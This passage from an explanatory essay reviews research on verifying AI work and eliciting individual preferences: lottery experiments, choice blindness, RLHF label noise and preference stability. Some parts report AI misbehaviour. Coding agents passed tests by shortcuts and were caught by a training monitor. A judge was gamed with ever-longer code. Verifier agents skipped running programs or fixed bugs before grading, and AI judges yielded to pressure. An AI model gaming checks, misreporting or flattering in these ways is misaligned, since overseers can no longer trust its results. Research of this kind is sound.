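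Preparation can make some of this checking easier. Wei notes that an answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and that good tests do the same for some programs. A programmer could write a test in which two guests book at once and then check every new version of the page in seconds, but somebody has to think of that situation first.

Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. His first condition for being easy to verify is that everyone agrees what a good solution is, and the wants discussed here often don't meet it. Consistent with this, Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his team at Anthropic spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks" without much progress, and that they don't really know why.

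### When checking becomes the harder part

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team argues that for coding agents (AI systems that write and run software), producing a complex solution is no longer difficult and checking it reliably has become the harder part. This reverses the old intuition that checking is easier. The team gives two reasons: people often notice what they left out of a request only after a failure, and training teaches a model to exploit the gaps in an imperfect check.

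The researchers tried four kinds of verifier, each for a different kind of work. For repairs to existing software, they used automated tests, which take few resources to run. But agents learned to pass some of the tests by shortcuts, such as looking up the original repair online, so the researchers added a monitor that penalized these shortcuts during training. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of tasks that the model passed by a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These figures rely on the same monitor to detect shortcuts, so any it missed would count as passes without one. The software's maintainers might also reject a repair that passes the tests without a shortcut.

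For web pages, the verifier was a language model with a checklist averaging 26 items per task. It ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.81 or 0.91, depending on the judge), but it matched people's verdicts in only 34–41% of head-to-head comparisons. A judge that ranks models well can therefore still be a poor substitute for a person when judging a single page. Models trained against a judge that saw only code and screenshots learned to raise their scores by writing increasingly long code. A version of the judge that tried out the pages in a real browser avoided this problem.

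For whole programs written from a description, the verifier was an agent that drew up a checklist, tested the program and graded it. Some early versions graded programs without running them, or fixed the bugs before grading. With the best instructions, an agent based on the model Qwen-Plus picked the best of up to four programs 67.4% of the time, according to the original project's tests. Adding more detailed rules lowered this to 59.6%.

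None of these experiments compared the effort of checking a result with the effort of producing it. They show that checks are unreliable and that training exploits their weaknesses. This supports Wentworth's worry but doesn't establish that checking is now harder than producing.

### The user as verifier

The remaining verifier in *The Verification Horizon* is the user, whom the Qwen team considers the most faithful judge because the intent is the user's own. The team collected 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant for their daily work. Qwen-Plus read the engineers' replies, which included no scores, and labeled the assistant's preceding work positive, neutral or negative. "No, revert it" is an explicit rejection, and rephrasing the same request is an implicit one. Qwen-Plus had to cite the engineer's words as evidence and choose neutral when the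 label was uncertain.

This produced 535,737 labeled rounds, each consisting of a user's message and the assistant's full response. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers rarely praised good work and usually moved on to the next request, which makes their silence hard to interpret. An engineer who moves on may be satisfied or may not have looked closely.

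The team compared three ways of training on these sessions. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate all of the assistant's responses equally. A second method gives approved responses slightly more weight and rejected ones slightly less. The third, Span-KTO, actively makes rejected responses less likely. For each stretch of work that an engineer approved or rejected, it calculates

r = log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

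Let z be the running average of r, and let σ be the S-shaped function that the Bradley–Terry model uses to turn score differences into probabilities. Apart from constant weights, training minimizes −σ(β(r − z)) for approved work and −σ(−β(r − z)) for rejected work, where β controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference between r and z. This pushes r up for approved work and down for rejected work. The model still imitates neutral responses in the ordinary way. Unlike the backflip method, this method doesn't need two outputs to compare, so it can learn from a single "revert it."

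Span-KTO scored highest on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, it solved 59.8% of the tasks, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. On Alibaba's internal Aone-bench, the scores were 28.1% and 14.8%. Reweighting helped much less, and giving rejected responses no weight lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, apparently because even rejected work contains a lot of useful code.

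These are good results for such indirect feedback, but the benchmarks tested coding and instruction following, and nobody asked the engineers whether they preferred the new model's work. The experiment shows that people's reactions contain information about what makes code correct. It doesn't show how much the model learned about the other things they wanted. An engineer can report a crash or a misunderstood request in the next message, but not a security hole that nobody has found or a design that will slow down next year's changes.

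## Do a person's choices or statements show better what they want?

People give evidence of what they want through statements (stated preferences), such as a prompt, a rule or a survey answer, and through choices (what economists call revealed preferences), such as buying one flight over another. A developer who wants a model to serve one person can use either kind to instruct the model and to test it, so it matters which is closer to what the person wants.

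A statement can be as precise as its writer likes, but it covers only what the writer thought of. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveler who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. Because she didn't think to mention layovers, the agent may follow her instruction and still pick a flight with an extremely long layover and a ticket she can't return.

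A choice is between concrete options, with all their details, but many different wants could explain it. Suppose a traveler once paid $1,100 for a flight with a short layover instead of $900 for one with a nine-hour layover. She may value her time highly, dislike the layover airport, or have been spending her employer's money. Seeing more of her choices would rule out some of these explanations, though a handful rarely leaves only one. She may also have clicked on the wrong flight, and people don't always make the same choice twice.

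### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

Ellis and Huang, economists at Monash University, compared the two kinds of evidence in an experiment with real money. Participants chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their own choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute writing. Part of their pay could depend on a lottery that an agent picked, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

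For each participant, the researchers set up two agents based on Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time. One agent got the 13 choices and the other got the written prompt. Both predicted what the participant would choose in 13 new pairs of lotteries. The participants also made these choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use them to grade the agents. The researchers analyzed 267 of the 296 people who finished. They excluded 23 who had pasted text into their prompts and six whose prompts contained nothing useful, such as "select A".

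| What the predictor had to go on | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices between "easy" pairs | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| The 13 choices, in a standard economic model | 75% |

Agents were three percentage points more accurate when given a person's choices than when given their prompts. The difference is reliable across the whole group but small for any individual, at less than half a question out of 13. An agent that knew nothing about the person could get 65%, because people often choose alike. The difference looks larger against that baseline, to which prompts added six points and choices added nine.

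Two choices predicted about as well as the prompt when they came from the hard pairs, which had no obvious answer, or from the "behavioral" pairs, which test for a well-known quirk in how people treat risk. Choices from the easy pairs gave little information about the person, because one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average, so nearly everyone picked it.

The quirk is that many people choose a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but when both probabilities are divided by four, so that the options are a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40, many of the same people switch to the $40. This violates expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, which weights the value of each prize by its probability. Under that theory, dividing both probabilities by the same number shouldn't change which option a person prefers. Ellis and Huang counted how many times,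 up to four, each participant showed this kind of pattern. Among people who never did, prompts and choices worked about equally well. Each additional instance lowered the prompt's accuracy by 4.1 points and the choices' accuracy by 2.6. They suggest that people who show the pattern have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe but still show up in what they choose.

The prompts fell short because of what the participants wrote in them. Given the same 13 choices and instructions, Claude wrote prompts that did about as well as the choices themselves. Its prompts were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239 for the participants' prompts. This differs from the articulability gap, where even a thorough search for written criteria left something out. A lottery has only a few prizes and probabilities, and words can describe a person's taste in lotteries quite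 well if someone finds the right ones.

The experiment favors choices, because the researchers also used choices as the standard. If someone writes "never risk a sure gain" and means it, but is tempted into gambling twice in the second round, the agent with the prompt loses two points for following a rule that the person might still defend. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when statements and choices diverge, for example because of impatience or a wish to look good.

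The main results held up when GPT-5.4 replaced Claude, with two differences. First, GPT wrote worse prompts than Claude. Agents using GPT's prompts did no better (71%) than agents using the participants' own, while GPT reached 74% with Claude's prompts. Second, when the prompt and the choices led to different predictions, as they did in about a quarter of cases, Claude agents that had both followed the prompt 67% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT agents. The second difference matters more to anyone who plans to give a model both kinds of evidence, because which kind the model relies on can depend on the model.

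### Why statements miss

Statements can be wrong as well as incomplete, because people may not know what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI draft. The emails differed in urgency, the effort they took to write, the sender's importance, and whether they were routine. Across 750 choices, only effort reliably predicted what people picked, and urgency didn't predict it at all. Yet when asked to rank the four factors, people put urgency first.

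Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which seems too strong. People ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average. Urgency may also have had opposite effects for different emails. People seemed to want help with urgent routine emails but not with urgent unusual ones, although that pattern wasn't statistically significant. Using people's stated priorities instead of their behavior also made little difference to predictions. A rule that weighted the factors by stated importance predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 61.3% for one that weighted them by behavior. Weighting all four factors equally predicted 58.9%, slightly better than using stated priorities.

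A larger dataset suggests that people's stated priorities can be sincere and still be of little use to a developer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes PRISM, a public collection in which 1,396 people rated how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI's answers, including creativity, factuality and safety. The same people then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. A person's statements and ratings would agree if, for example, someone who said they cared a lot about creativity also gave more creative answers higher ratings.

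Whether people's stated priorities matched their choices depended on how the researchers measured creativity and the other qualities. When the measures were computed from the text, such as the variety of its vocabulary, the priorities didn't predict which answers people rated highly. When the researchers instead scored each model by how other participants had perceived its answers, the priorities matched the ratings. People apparently did favor the qualities they said they valued, as readers perceive those qualities. But a developer can't learn from "be creative" which features of a text a particular person will find creative.

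People's concrete requests predicted how much weight they gave length when they rated answers, but their rankings of the seven qualities didn't. People who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more.

Chen and colleagues also found limits to what choices show about one person. Knowing something about the individual improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's taste improved them by 1.11. People differed in stable ways, especially in their preferences about length, but half of them had six conversations or fewer, too little data to estimate those differences well. Thirteen lottery choices were far more informative in Ellis and Huang's study. That may be because two lotteries differ in only a few numbers, while two answers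 to a question can differ in hundreds of ways.

Asking people questions can recover some of what their statements leave out. Someone who wants lighthearted humor in a social media feed, for example, may not have considered how much sarcasm is too much. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe the feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. An AI interviewer then questioned some of them about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it, and which kinds of posts would help or spoil it. The others got similar guidance in writing and revised their descriptions on their own.

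The system then used the old and new descriptions to build feeds of real posts. Among people who had the interview, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the old one and 23% were neutral. Among those who revised alone, preferences split almost evenly. A second attempt wasn't enough by itself, so the interview questions seem to have made the difference. Still, more than half of the people interviewed didn't prefer the new feed.

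### Picking the model that has learned one's wants

Results in the lottery experiment varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent with the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Some of this variation is luck, since with only 13 questions, a single one can decide which agent does better. But it may be possible to let each person use whichever kind of evidence works better for them, if they know which one does.

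Before the second round, Ellis and Huang had each participant decide whether an agent acting for them should get their choices or their prompt. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that turned out to be more accurate, which is not significantly better than chance. Most participants (82%) chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the errors came mostly from wrong expectations rather than careless picking. Those who picked the prompt expected it to do better, but on average it did worse.

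This is a different ability from judging a result. A participant could know which of two lotteries she preferred without knowing which of two agents had learned to choose as she would. The same may be true of anyone who likes a few outputs and concludes that the system understands them. But the experiment doesn't test that directly, because participants made the decision without seeing either agent's picks. They were predicting how well their own evidence would work, and some might have chosen better after seeing the results.

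In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that sends surplus food to places such as shelters and food pantries. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm to suggest where each donation should go. The researchers proposed building a model of each person involved, including staff, volunteers, donors and recipients, and having the models vote.

They built each model in two ways. In the first, people saw two possible recipients, described by features such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation, and picked one. After 40 to 50 choices, a program estimated how much weight the person gave each feature. In the second, people wrote their own scoring rules, such as how many points a high poverty rate should earn. Many then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons, because writing the rules had changed or settled their views.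 One volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favored large organizations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't count.

To compare the two models, people answered 50 new comparisons. A researcher then spent an hour or more with each person, showing them graphs of both models labeled only X and Y. Together they went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the person. Of the 15 people who got this far, ten said the model learned from their choices represented them better, and five said their own rules did.

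The learned models were also somewhat more accurate. For the 14 people with complete results, they matched an average of 83% of the new answers, compared with 78% for the rules. Individual results ranged from 56% to 94%, and for three people the rules were more accurate. Lee and colleagues caution that the group was small and that many people had built the learned model last, so it reflected their latest thinking. An earlier paper, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), reported roughly 90% accuracy for models learned from this project's comparisons.

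Two participants chose between their own rules and a learned model for reasons other than accuracy. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his rules, even though they matched only 76% of his answers and the model matched 90%. He didn't trust his answers, and he thought a policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. A staff member at the nonprofit chose the learned model. Her rules favored poorer areas, but the comparisons had made her think about day-to-day operations, and the model learned from them put more weight on travel time. She found her rules appealing as an ideal, but judged that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

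Neither of them was clearly wrong. Scoring models only by how well they predict choices would have meant overruling the director, even though he had seen all the evidence and had a reason for his decision.

### When choices mislead

The director's distrust of his own choices makes more sense for choices that people make quickly and regret. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who goes by the guest's behavior will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away. The host would see the same behavior if the bowl held salad, but then refilling it would probably be right.

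They turn this into a mathematical model of someone scrolling through a feed. While the user is still interested, each item is worth v on average, and it takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that the user still wants more. There is also a probability p that an item pulls the user on to the next one before they have thought about leaving. On average, the user gets 1/(1 − q) items that they want and then scrolls through another p/(1 − p) before getting away. This gives

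benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length of the session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.9 and there is no pull (p = 0), the average session is 10 items long and the user gains 5. Suppose the company then changes what it shows, and the average session grows to 14 items. This could happen for two reasons, which the company can't tell apart from session length alone. If the new items hold people's real interest for longer, so that q rises to about 0.93, the user's gain rises to 7. If the items are only harder to put down, so that p rises to 0.8, the gain falls to 1.

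Suppose the company takes the longer sessions as a good sign and keeps going in the second direction. When p reaches about 0.83, sessions average 15 items and the user gains nothing. Beyond that, visits do more harm than good, so a user who can foresee this stops coming. The company sees engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to quitting "cold turkey". The company in their model wants only to make users happy and has misread the evidence, so the argument doesn't depend on greed.

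The model assumes that what people want on reflection is what they really want, which someone who enjoys an evening of scrolling might dispute. It also doesn't establish how often feeds resemble chips. Some content is both hard to stop viewing and worth seeing, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that longer sessions with such content can be good for users up to a point and bad beyond it.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of mismatch on Twitter, now X. The site ranked tweets by predicting engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Users read all the tweets in random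 order and said what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier than the recent ones by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate difference, and more hostile to the reader's political opponents by 0.24. Users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better overall (by 0.06), but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets than when tweets appeared in chronological order. The algorithm was therefore a clear success judged by users' behavior, but not by what they said about the tweets.

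Milli and colleagues call these answers stated preferences, but they are closer to recognition judgments, because each user was looking at an actual tweet. The study therefore compares two reactions to the same kind of output, one quick and one considered. It doesn't suggest that a written description of the ideal feed would have done better than clicks.

The researchers also simulated a feed based on users' considered reactions. From the roughly 20 tweets each user had judged, they kept the ten the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. That may be bad for political life, but it may also be exactly what those users wanted. Because the simulation drew on only about 20 tweets per user, half of them picked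 by the engagement algorithm, it can't show how users would have reacted to a wider selection, including more civil tweets from opponents.

These results are consistent with the lottery experiment, where participants compared two options side by side, with the odds and average payments on the screen and money at stake. Someone scrolling through a feed makes dozens of tiny decisions, many without noticing. So the evidence called "revealed preference" ranges from very good to very poor, and a tester who relies on choices should consider how much thought went into them.

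### Asking people whether they feel understood

A person can also say directly whether a system seems to share their values. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers a professor's email. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The professor has turned down such requests before, so the assistant politely refuses, but this time the professor would have said yes. The assistant had plenty of past choices to learn from but drew the wrong rule.

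One questionnaire measures how aligned a system seems to its user. It has 13 statements that people rate from 1 to 5, narrowed down from 1,429 questions in earlier studies with the help of experts and several hundred survey participants. A short version has six. Eight of the 13 statements concern whether the system understands the user, such as "knows why I prefer a certain action". The other five concern whether its actions fit what the user wants, such as "led me away from what I wanted", which counts against the system.

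The researchers showed people good and bad versions of the same system to check that the scores respond to real differences. One pair of videos showed a self-driving car making a left turn, either carefully or riskily. In the other pair, a travel agent either planned a budget trip to London or mistook London for London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The bad versions scored much lower on actions, by 0.81 standard deviations for the car and 0.96 for the travel agent. Scores for understanding dropped less, by 0.24 and 0.45. People's sense that a system understands them apparently depends only partly on whether it does the task well.

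Choices and verdicts may show that a person rejects an output without showing whether they think the system misread them or understood them but failed to produce what they wanted. The questionnaire is useful mainly because it separates these two reasons. Its scores can also help compare two versions of a system on the same people, but they don't show whether either version is good enough, because there are no norms for what counts as a high score.

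The scores also measure an impression, and they overlap considerably with trust (correlations of about 0.6). Participants in these studies mostly watched or read about somebody else's interaction, so they had to imagine "what I wanted". Nobody has yet checked whether the systems people score highly also predict those people's choices well. Hegemann and colleagues raise the possibility of training models on the questionnaire, but warn that a model might then learn to appear understanding without understanding any better. They recommend pairing the scores with measures of behavior that don't depend on the user's impression.

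## Are a person's judgments stable enough to test against?

A tester who uses a person's verdicts as the standard assumes the person would give the same verdicts again. Suppose the woman looking for a flat says yes to a listing on Monday and no to the same listing on Thursday. No model can match both answers, and a tester who saw only Thursday's would count a "yes" from the model as a mistake. How much this matters depends on how often people change their answers and whether they had a settled preference at all.

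### Preferences that form during the question

People often rank the same options differently depending on how they are asked. For example, they may pick A over B when they have to choose, but give B the higher score when they rate each one. Such reversals violate procedure invariance, the requirement that two fair ways of asking give the same ranking. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, treats them as evidence that people often construct a preference while answering instead of reporting one they already have. He asks in what sense preferences exist if different procedures produce different rankings. A model trained on people's choices could therefore fail a test that uses their ratings, even if it predicted the choices perfectly.

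People may also not know why they prefer something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had affected their choice, nearly all of them denied it.

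Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied being influenced by the stockings' position because they didn't want to look silly. People also don't always favor the item on the right, and *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several experiments in which they favored the middle. Because the stockings were identical, shoppers asked to explain their choice had to invent a difference or refuse to answer. The experiment is good evidence that people can give false reasons for a choice, but it doesn't suggest that they would have picked a torn pair because it was on the right.

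### Swapping what people chose

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people would notice being given the option they had rejected. An experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

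Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% including those they reported afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice in as much detail and with as much confidence as they explained their real choices. Some praised features that only the wrong face had. Others described the face they had actually picked, for example by mentioning a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

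Some people who seem blind to the swaps may notice them but be too polite to say so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) measured people's pupils as well as their behavior, and concluded that people detect the swaps but hesitate to report them. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable, perhaps because it is easier to point out a mistake to someone who seems likely to make them.

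### Choice blindness in AI training

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the trick to the kind of comparison that developers use for RLHF. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. After some choices, they saw a new page with one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked why. In four rounds per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

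The 50 participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them reported none. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% figure makes that example look more typical than it is. Wu had language models sort the justifications by which response they described, then checked the results by hand. Only 21% matched the swapped response. Another 34.5% matched the response the person had originally picked, and 35.5% were too vague to match either ("Good response. I like it"). The remaining 9% reported the swap.

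A person can have a preference and still fail to notice a substitution. They may have had a good reason for picking one response, forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts it was, and believed the screen when it showed the other one as their choice. The justifications that described the original response suggest that people often retained something of their first judgment. Wu would have had to show them the same pairs again later to find out whether their preferences were stable, and the paper leaves that for future work.

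The 91% is also not an error rate for training data, because in ordinary labeling the company records the person's click and nobody swaps it. Wu argues that people who notice a swap and stay silent still produce a corrupted label, but Wu introduced the only corruption in this experiment.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Wu had fifteen language models, all well behind today's best, compare 200 pairs of responses and explain their choices. Wu then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other response. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. The models could still see their earlier answers, so they may have caught the error just by rereading them. When Wu had them choose without giving reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance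 rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly every false claim.

Models gave in to pressure much more often than to misattribution. When Wu correctly stated the model's choice but added, without giving an argument, that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. This median covers thirteen models because a coding error spoiled the condition for two others. An AI judge that gives in this easily is a poor substitute for a person's verdict, since whoever talks to it last can change the result.

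### How wrong labels affect a reward model

Wu then measured how much damage wrong labels do by training two reward models on Anthropic's public collection of about 160,000 comparisons, with some of the labels reversed at random. The smaller model lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on correctly labeled test pairs when 10% of labels were reversed, and 4.5 points when 30% were. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. The gap halved with about 16% of labels wrong in the smaller model's training data and 33% in the larger model's.

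This sounds alarming, but the Bradley–Terry formula predicts most of it. If people prefer A to B with probability p, reversing a fraction s of the labels at random changes the probability in the data to

s + (1 − 2s)p

A pair whose scores differ by 1 has p of about 73%. Reversing 10% of labels lowers this to 68%, a score difference of about 0.78, so A still ranks above B. If the errors are random and affect fewer than half the labels, a reward model with enough data can still learn the right order. This is reassuring about random mistakes, but it also means a developer can't use accuracy to tell whether the labels are clean.

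Errors on close calls did far more harm than errors on clear ones. Both reward models lost nearly all their signal when Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, but kept most of it when he reversed the 30% with the largest. People who waver on close calls probably do less damage, because they give some answers each way, while Wu reversed every close pair.

Wu tested the effect on outputs with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The reward model trained on unaltered labels then graded the picks. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and with half the labels reversed they did not improve on it. Yet every reward model, including the one trained with half the labels reversed, gave its own picks higher scores as N rose from 1 to 64.

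Some of these results could be predicted from arithmetic alone. Reversing half the labels at random leaves no information in them, and the highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of two, whatever the scores mean. An accuracy check would also have caught the worst case, where accuracy had fallen to chance. But the experiment clearly shows that a rising reward score is no evidence that the outputs are getting better.

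### Answers without opinions behind them

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found only a weak relationship on several issues. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the data used to train AI contain many such "non-attitudes", and that developers should look for them before working out how to combine people's preferences.

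Ghafouri and colleagues place answers on a spectrum. Non-attitudes, at one end, carry no information about what the person values. Constructed preferences carry some, but the answer depends on what the person was thinking about at the time. Genuine preferences persist over time, stay the same when the question is reworded, and predict what people do. They also set aside "measurement artifacts", such as a rating from someone who misread the task.

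To tell these apart, they propose repeating a question later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, and asking several questions about the same value. But someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all these checks, even if the developer meant "kind".

They tried the first check on PRISM, the collection of rated AI conversations. They found 44 cases in which one person had rated the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another gave 87 and later 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

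These examples are hard to explain as settled preferences, but they don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on the researchers' own view of what a person could reasonably care about. A rating of "Hi there!" might reflect the rest of the conversation more than the greeting.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts were worded differently but had the same meaning, a person's ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person rated one version of a request to override a reactor's safety controls 100 and another version 0.

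Their most striking figure is that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of the prompts. But "inconsistent" has a special meaning here, because it doesn't require anyone to have changed an answer. For each theme, such as privacy, the researchers calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within the theme / variance expected from a random set of that person's ratings

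Someone who rates one privacy prompt 10 and another 90 gets a high score, even if the second prompt is much worse. People with low scores also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. The filter may therefore remove lenient raters and those who distinguish sharply between prompts, along with careless ones. This could change majority verdicts even if everyone's preferences were genuine.

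The simulated majorities also came from only five raters at a time. Keeping only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and keeping only the less consistent half changed it on 11. So the choice of raters affects the verdict, but the experiment doesn't show which verdicts were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

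### Asking the same question again

A more direct way to measure stability is to repeat the question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in, for example, how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. In the larger of two studies, the researchers analyzed answers from 52 people over up to ten sessions in two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, including the same six pairs of patients in shuffled order so that people would be less likely to recognize them.

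Boerstler and colleagues defined stability as the share of a person's answers that match that person's own most common answer. Stability averaged above 99% on three pairs with an obvious answer. On three controversial pairs it was 86–88%, so people departed from their usual answer about one time in eight. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

People changed their answers more when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims, so their judgments were unstable mostly on close calls. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual one (on one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1), and when a window asked them to confirm each choice, they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

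A model trained on one session reflects some of this instability. The researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time, only about six points more than models of different people, which agreed 73.4% of the time. Part of the disagreement came from fitting each model to only 60 answers, because even models of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule agreed only 88.6% of the time.

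A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. It followed 404 people over three to five sessions, and participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6–20% of the time on average. Models trained on each person's choices made errors 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable. For the least stable group, errors usually grew more frequent with time after training.

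It is hard for a developer to tell whether a person's judgments are stable enough to test against. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, some participants relied more and more over the sessions on the factor they considered most important. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or working out what they believed, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. Criteria drift also makes it hard to know whether to trust a person's earlier or later judgments.

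The time between repeats matters too. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision but returned to their earlier state within a week, and within 15 minutes in a second experiment. A verdict can therefore reflect a preference that lasted only about as long as the decision.

### The ceiling that self-agreement sets

Self-agreement is how often a person gives the same verdict when shown the same item again. It limits how well any model can do on a test that uses single verdicts. Suppose the woman looking for a flat goes through 100 listings twice and gives the same verdict on 82 of them. Assume she has a settled verdict on each listing, but each time she answers there is a probability e that she gives the opposite one, independently of her other answers. Her two verdicts agree if both are her settled verdict or if both are slips:

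self-agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

For this to equal 0.82, e(1 − e) must be 0.09, so e is 0.1. A perfect model always gives her settled verdict, but it matches any single answer only when she doesn't slip, with probability 1 − e, or 90%. Solving for e in general gives

ceiling = (1 + √(2 × self-agreement − 1))/2

| Self-agreement | Highest expected score for a model |
|---|---|
| 98% | 99% |
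| 90% | 95% |
| 82% | 90% |
| 68% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% |

A perfect model would agree with this woman more often than she agrees with herself, because she can slip in either of her two answers when they are compared with each other, but only in one when it is compared with the model's. If a tester required 95% agreement with her, even a perfect model could pass only by luck.

The same reasoning applies to imperfect models. If a model gives her settled verdict with probability a, and its mistakes are unrelated to her slips, its expected score is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. With e at 0.1, a model that scores 82% gives her settled verdict 90% of the time and agrees with her as often as she agrees with herself.

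The stability figures from the kidney study compare each answer with the person's usual one, so they correspond roughly to 1 − e, not to self-agreement. If stability is 86%, a perfect model would match about 86% of single answers, and two answers from the same person to the same question would agree only about 76% of the time.

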